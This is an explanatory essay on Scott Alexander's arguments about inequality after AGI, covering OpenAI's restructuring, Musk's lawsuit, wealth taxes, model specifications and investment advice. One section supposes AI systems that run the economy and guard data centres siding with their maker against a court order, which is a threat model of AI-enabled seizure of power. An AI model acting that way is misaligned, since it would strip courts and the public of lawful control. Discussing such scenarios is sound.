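Alexander notes that Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, and he expects people to give the 0.0001% to 1% that his scenarios require. But most of that American money stays in America. Sharing 1% equally across the world would bring everyone to today's world average, which is well below what most Americans live on.

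The savings calculation assumes that ordinary investments keep up with the economy. If most of the gains go to new companies that outsiders can't buy into, and the $25,000 grows only 10-fold, it becomes $250,000. Both calculations also assume that necessities don't rise in price along with everything else. If land became 100 times more expensive, $2.5 million would buy only as much of it as $25,000 buys now, which is the problem Yudkowsky raised.

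One reader gave perhaps a 15% chance to something like the first row, with AI cutting the number of jobs by two thirds while raising output by only a fifth. Keeping the people who had lost their jobs at today's average income would then take more than half of everything the economy produced. Alexander concedes that people in the first industries AI disrupts may have "a very bad time" before the great growth arrives, that they may be numerous, and that the wait may outlast their savings. He won't call them a permanent underclass, because their suffering would end, but he agrees that they should save for that period. Someone who spends $50,000 a year would use up $25,000 of savings in six months, leaving nothing for later growth to multiply by 100.

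He also concedes that coups by AI executives, rule by a tiny oligarchy and a gradual loss of human control are serious concerns. But he argues that they threaten democracy and freedom more than anyone's standard of living, and that going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune wouldn't protect a person from them. He thinks the extra money would mostly buy pride, and he cites Dolly Parton to show that wealth is only one source of status.

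### Relying on the rich to give

People without capital would still depend on someone choosing to give them money. Readers asked what would happen if Amodei broke his pledge, or if the winner were Sam Altman of OpenAI or somebody who had promised nothing. Others replied that one generous winner would be enough. One counted 236 signatories to the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth, and another asked who had forced Bill Gates to give away so much.

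How generous the winner must be depends on how much the economy grows. In Alexander's millionfold case, ten per cent of Amodei's wealth covers the necessary 0.0001% if he owns 0.001% of everything. A reader put his fortune at $3.7 billion, which is roughly that share of the world's wealth today. In the 100-fold case, he would have to own a tenth of everything for ten per cent of his wealth to be enough. The joke about the moon is therefore reasonable if people settle space, but it is a poor guide to what would happen with less growth.

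Sceptics pointed to how rich people behave now. Jeff Bezos moved to Florida after Washington state began taxing capital gains, although the tax would have cost him well under 1% of a fortune that one reader put at $242 billion. Another reader, who had spent a career working with charities, found most wealthy donors sincere but had never seen them give enough, with few enough conditions, to raise living standards for most of the people they meant to help.

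Another reader thought today's rich couldn't solve every problem even if they paid President Biden's proposed minimum tax on people worth over $100 million, which would have covered only about 0.8% of federal spending. After enormous growth, a tiny contribution could be enough. This is a fair reason to expect more from future donors than from present ones, but recipients would still have no right to the money and no recourse if it stopped.

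### Rich, but permanently behind

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario for how governments should handle AI, offered a more secure arrangement. Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, every American gets a dividend tied to the supply of computing power. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. In the epilogue, people also receive claims on resources in space and can sell those claims.

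The LessWrong post *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to letting people sell their claims to galaxies, because the rich could buy them up and turn wealth from before AGI into permanent ownership. Its main argument is that this would affect how long people live, not just what luxuries they have. A mind would need energy to keep running, and a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so the owner of a single galaxy would die about a thousand times sooner. If that is right, no amount of wealth is enough, and Alexander's case from abundance fails. However, it is hard to know how much anyone would mind dying sooner once they had lived a few billion years.

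The post proposes banning the sale of these claims, as countries ban the sale of organs. As a warning, it cites post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary people received shares in state companies but sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. It also suggests allocating only the nearest 1,000 light years at first and leaving the rest for later generations to distribute. A commenter noted that people might clone themselves to claim more.

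Simon Lermen, in *on owning galaxies*, thinks the discussion shows a lack of imagination and doubts that anyone will ever trade company shares for moons. Alexander replied in the comments that property rights surviving was one of many possible outcomes. He argued that AIs might keep following the written rules their companies train them on, and that nobody would have time to replace the economic system during the transition. He quoted an ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario he co-wrote, in which money survives and everyone has "enough", but even the richest tycoons rank below the few people who control the AIs.

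## What could be done before AGI arrives

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses "technofeudalism" for a future in which a few owners of AI-era capital stay at the top of society permanently. He considers three ways to prevent it: hold AI companies to a structure that gives most of their profits to the public, tax wealth, or ensure that AI systems obey a democratic government rather than the company that built them. A lot has happened on the first two since January 2025, but little of it went as he hoped.

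### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but capped investors' returns at 100 times their stake. Someone who put in $1 million could get back at most $100 million, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

The cap would not affect an ordinary success. An investor whose $1 million grew 50-fold would keep all $50 million. If it grew 10,000-fold, the investor would keep $100 million and the other $9.9 billion would go to the nonprofit. Alexander guessed that the idea had been to build superintelligence, obtain nearly all the money in the world, repay investors with a small fraction of it and distribute the rest as a UBI. He thought this was about as socially responsible as an AI company could be.

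The cap still had gaps. An investor who received $100 million early in the boom could put it into a company without a cap, and the rule would have no effect if a rival reached AGI first. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has relied on a different safeguard. It is a public benefit company, which Alexander's follow-up post of early 2025, *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout*, describes as much closer to a normal business. At the time, a trust whose members had no financial stake in Anthropic could choose three of its five directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders could overrule the trust. This arrangement affects who runs Anthropic but doesn't limit what its investors earn.

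### The plan to buy out the nonprofit

Over Christmas 2024, OpenAI announced that it wanted to become a for-profit company with a charity attached. Alexander feared that investors would "capture the Singularity" while the charity paid for some hospitals. He asked readers to help him understand the plan, and the follow-up post draws on an account from someone who had studied it in depth but wasn't an insider.

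As the post describes the plan, a new company would buy OpenAI from the nonprofit and pay with its own shares. This can work if nonprofit control lowers OpenAI's value. Suppose OpenAI is worth $30 billion under the nonprofit and $100 billion outside it, and the new company offers 40% of its shares. The nonprofit ends up with $40 billion in shares in place of a $30 billion asset, and the new company's other owners get $60 billion. Both sides gain in today's dollars, but the nonprofit gives up 60% of whatever OpenAI later becomes.

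One objection was that the price was too low. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested paying $40 billion, when investors had just valued the company at $157 billion on condition that it left the nonprofit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later fell out with Altman, offered $97.4 billion, which made $40 billion harder to defend to regulators. The other objection was that no price could be fair, because the nonprofit existed to create AI for humanity's benefit, and spending $40 billion on good causes would not replace running the company that creates it.

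Alexander was unsure whether any of this would matter after a Singularity. If OpenAI ended up with all the money in the world and a charity held 51% of its shares, investors would become a caste of "mega-plutocrats", but the charity might fund a basic income with its share. He thought a scenario where OpenAI ends up "creating God yet also remains subject to the Attorney General of ..." was unlikely. But he allowed for one such case, taken from the economist Robin Hanson, in which many AIs and companies are about equally powerful and might keep existing property and corporate law to settle disputes. The charity's exact percentage could then matter enormously.

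### What the nonprofit kept

OpenAI dropped the plan for a complete split in May 2025, as The Decoder reported, and completed a different restructuring on 28 October. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All shareholders now own the same ordinary stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value, so their profits are no longer capped.

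The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation gets additional equity, and the further the price is above that target, the more it gets. OpenAI calls the amount "significant" but gives no figure. If AGI arrives soon, the Foundation would have to wait until 2040 for these shares, perhaps a decade after the resulting boom began.

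As a simplified example of what ending the cap could cost the nonprofit, suppose investors had put in $20 billion, all under a 100-fold cap, and were first in line for profits. They could take out at most $2 trillion. The table compares the nonprofit's receipts under those terms with its receipts from a fixed 26% stake, leaving out the warrant and any later sale of new shares.

| Total paid to OpenAI's owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
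|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $98 trillion | $26 trillion |

So under the new rules the nonprofit does better if OpenAI is merely one of the most successful companies in history, but far worse in the kind of future Alexander was writing about. People who see the deal as a loss to the public can also point to the Foundation's plans. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, announced that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against the risks of AI. These may be excellent causes, but they are close to what Alexander predicted, and nobody outside the Foundation has a right to any of the money.

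The case for calling it a rescue is that the December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, whereas the Foundation still appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. Taylor writes that OpenAI made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. But nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the Foundation's control depends on people overruling decisions they may have made themselves.

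The size of the Foundation's stake is weaker evidence of a rescue than it seems. Altman first suggested $40 billion, about 25% of a company valued at $157 billion, and the Foundation ended up with 26% of a company valued at $500 billion. Its holding is worth three times as much mostly because OpenAI's valuation tripled. Compared with the earlier plan, the nonprofit gained control and the warrant.

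### Musk's lawsuit

Musk had given the nonprofit $44 million in its early years and sued, arguing that OpenAI had used a charitable gift to build a business. In early 2025 the judge refused to block the restructuring before a trial, but she indicated that the case would be strong if Musk could show that his donation came with conditions. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who followed the case, gave him a 45% chance of winning.

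On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a jury in Oakland found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its unanimous verdict and dismissed the claims, according to the German broadcaster DW. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The verdict removed a threat to OpenAI's new structure, but the jurors never ruled on whether the company had betrayed its founding purpose, and the verdict didn't settle whether the public had lost something it was owed. Alexander suggested pushing the company back towards its structure of around 2020. Anyone who wants to do that would now probably have to persuade the Foundation or the attorneys general, who have already negotiated over the deal.

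### Taxing wealth before the Singularity

Alexander expected voters to tax capital once it no longer depended on human capitalists, but he thought campaigning for a wealth tax beforehand was a poor use of effort. Senator Elizabeth Warren, Piketty and other influential people were already fighting for one and losing, and he expected them to keep losing for at least four years after Donald Trump's election. He wrote that everyone who believed in a coming Singularity, working together, couldn't add a percentage point to their chances.

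In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare. According to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), 52% of voters rejected it. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. State lawmakers can't override the ban, so only another ballot measure can lift it.

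Alexander was right about the result, but the vote was closer than his argument might suggest. The tax got about 48% of the vote even though its opponents included the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and outspent its supporters ten to one. The committee against it raised more than $333 million, including large donations from technology billionaires such as Google co-founder Sergey Brin. LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that the healthcare workers' union behind the measure plans to try again in 2028. A couple of percentage points would have changed the outcome, and people who have made money from AI could plausibly make up that difference, although they would also be the ones paying the tax.

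Voters were more supportive of taxes on high incomes. Washington state upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado adopted a graduated income tax, and Californians extended a higher rate on incomes above $371,000. Unlike a wealth tax, an income tax usually counts a gain only when the owner sells the asset. A founder whose shares rise a hundredfold can postpone the tax by keeping them, and after AGI most income would be gains of this kind.

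Proposition 40 would not have done much about a permanent hierarchy either. A fortune growing 30% a year makes up a one-time loss of 5% in about two months. The billionaire's share of all wealth would stay 5% lower than it would have been, but the measure would not keep reducing it. The result on Proposition 42 may matter more to Alexander's argument. He was counting on voters to change their minds after the Singularity, and Californians would now have to repeal that proposition's ban before their state could act. The ban doesn't bind the federal government.

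Public ownership, such as the computing dividend proposed in *AI 2040*, would avoid some of this difficulty by giving people a claim before the fortunes exist. Unlike a wealth tax, it would not require taking anything back from owners who have already become powerful. A government would still have to be willing to set it up, and companies would have good reasons to resist.

### Whom AI systems obey

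If a democracy would tax the owners of AI anyway, the priority is to ensure that the country is still a democracy when AGI arrives. Alexander therefore suggests looking at model specifications, the documents in which AI companies describe how their systems should behave. He wonders whether anyone is asking the government to check them for an instruction to side with the parent company in a conflict. He thinks a polite letter from the White House could get a company to write "the US government" instead, and that this change "might have cosmic ramifications later on".

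One line could matter a great deal if, for example, a company's AIs run most of the economy and guard its data centres. Suppose a court orders the company to pay a new tax and the company refuses. Today the court could send police officers, and the company's own staff might refuse to break the law. If AIs have replaced both the police and the staff, the outcome depends on whose instructions the AIs follow.

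But "the government" is ambiguous. A president who cancelled an election would also be giving orders on behalf of the government, and an AI that always deferred to the White House would help that president. Alexander wants to protect democracy, so the line he needs would be much harder to write than a change of one name. It would have to refer to courts, legislatures and lawful elections, and specify what the AI should do when they disagree.

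The companies' documents mostly put the company first. The versions of the Model Spec that OpenAI published in 2025 rank OpenAI's rules above instructions from developers, and developers above users. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 likewise ranks Anthropic above business customers and users, though Anthropic doesn't ask for blind obedience. Neither company gives governments a rank of their own, so a government agency that uses a model ranks as a customer.

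Anthropic's document addresses part of Alexander's worry. It gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say on safety, on the grounds that current law and custom make Anthropic responsible for Claude. But it also directs Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. An AI that followed this rule might refuse to help its maker defy a court, which is closer to what Alexander wants than obedience to whoever is president. It would also have to judge for itself what counts as illegitimate, and Alexander doubted that companies would trust an AI with such moral judgments.

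Published rules are also a limited safeguard. The company can rewrite them or train a system in ways they don't describe, and Anthropic's constitution doesn't cover some of its specialised models. An outside check would therefore have to examine the models' training and behaviour as well as the rules.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept limits (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, October 2026). The dispute is over what a customer may do with a model, whereas Alexander asks whose orders the model would follow if its maker's conflicted with the state's.

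### Alexander's advice to individuals

Alexander also asks how someone might end up among the owners if prevention fails. He mostly suggests getting rich in the usual way, but he also prefers shares to bonds if the economy grows by orders of magnitude, because a bond pays a fixed sum. If the economy grew 100-fold, a bond that promised $10,000 would still pay $10,000, while $10,000 in shares that kept pace would be worth $1 million.

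Alexander doubts that AI shares are a better investment than the whole market. The main gains from the computing revolution didn't go to IBM, nor did those from the internet go to Yahoo. He thought the chip designer Nvidia looked like a good bet for the early stages, but its work is intellectual, so a superintelligence could replace it, and an investor would have to switch to physical capital at some point. He prefers index funds because the expected gain is so large that it seems silly to risk missing it.

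To illustrate his reasoning, suppose an index fund is certain to grow 100-fold, while one AI company has a one-in-ten chance of growing 1,000-fold and otherwise fails. The average return is the same, but a person who picks the company has a nine-in-ten chance of being left with nothing in an economy without jobs. The weakness of index funds is that they hold only listed companies, and Trammell and Millidge both expect much of the growth to happen elsewhere.

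Alexander also expects anything that future people can't make more of to "balloon in value", including land on Earth and authentic art. He is less sure about cryptocurrencies. Bitcoin has a limit of 21 million coins, but that doesn't stop anyone from creating a rival, and he worries that superintelligences would invent a much better currency and leave the owners of the old ones with nothing. He admits that Bitcoin has stayed on top so far despite being technologically creaky. He doesn't discuss the risk that governments would tax land, which would be among the easiest things to tax because its owner can't hide it or move it abroad.

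In *Open Thread 415* (January 2026), Alexander replied to people who thought they had to join an AI company or become serfs. He argued that employees' main advantage is company stock, but that anyone can buy shares in Google or get indirect exposure to OpenAI and Anthropic through Microsoft and Amazon. A Google employee who keeps 75% of their money in Google stock is in the same position as an outsider who does so, and he advises both against it.

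Alexander expected that people might soon be able to buy shares in OpenAI and Anthropic directly, but only Anthropic went public by the end of the year. It began trading on 19 November as a $1.5 trillion company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing on 8 June, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). But in September Altman ruled out going public in 2026, citing unfinished work on safety, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026).

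Anthropic's offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for ordinary investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). That is at most about $16 billion, or roughly 1% of the company, though anyone can now buy shares on the market.

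The listing makes Alexander's argument stronger for the future than for the past. People who joined Anthropic early received shares as part of their pay, when the company was worth far less. Someone buying at $1.5 trillion would make 100 times their money only if the company reached $150 trillion, more than the world now produces in a year. The outsider also needs savings to invest. And stock is the main difference between an employee and an outsider only if ownership determines who has power. If control of the AIs determines it instead, the few insiders who could influence whom the systems obey would have an advantage that no one can buy on a stock exchange.
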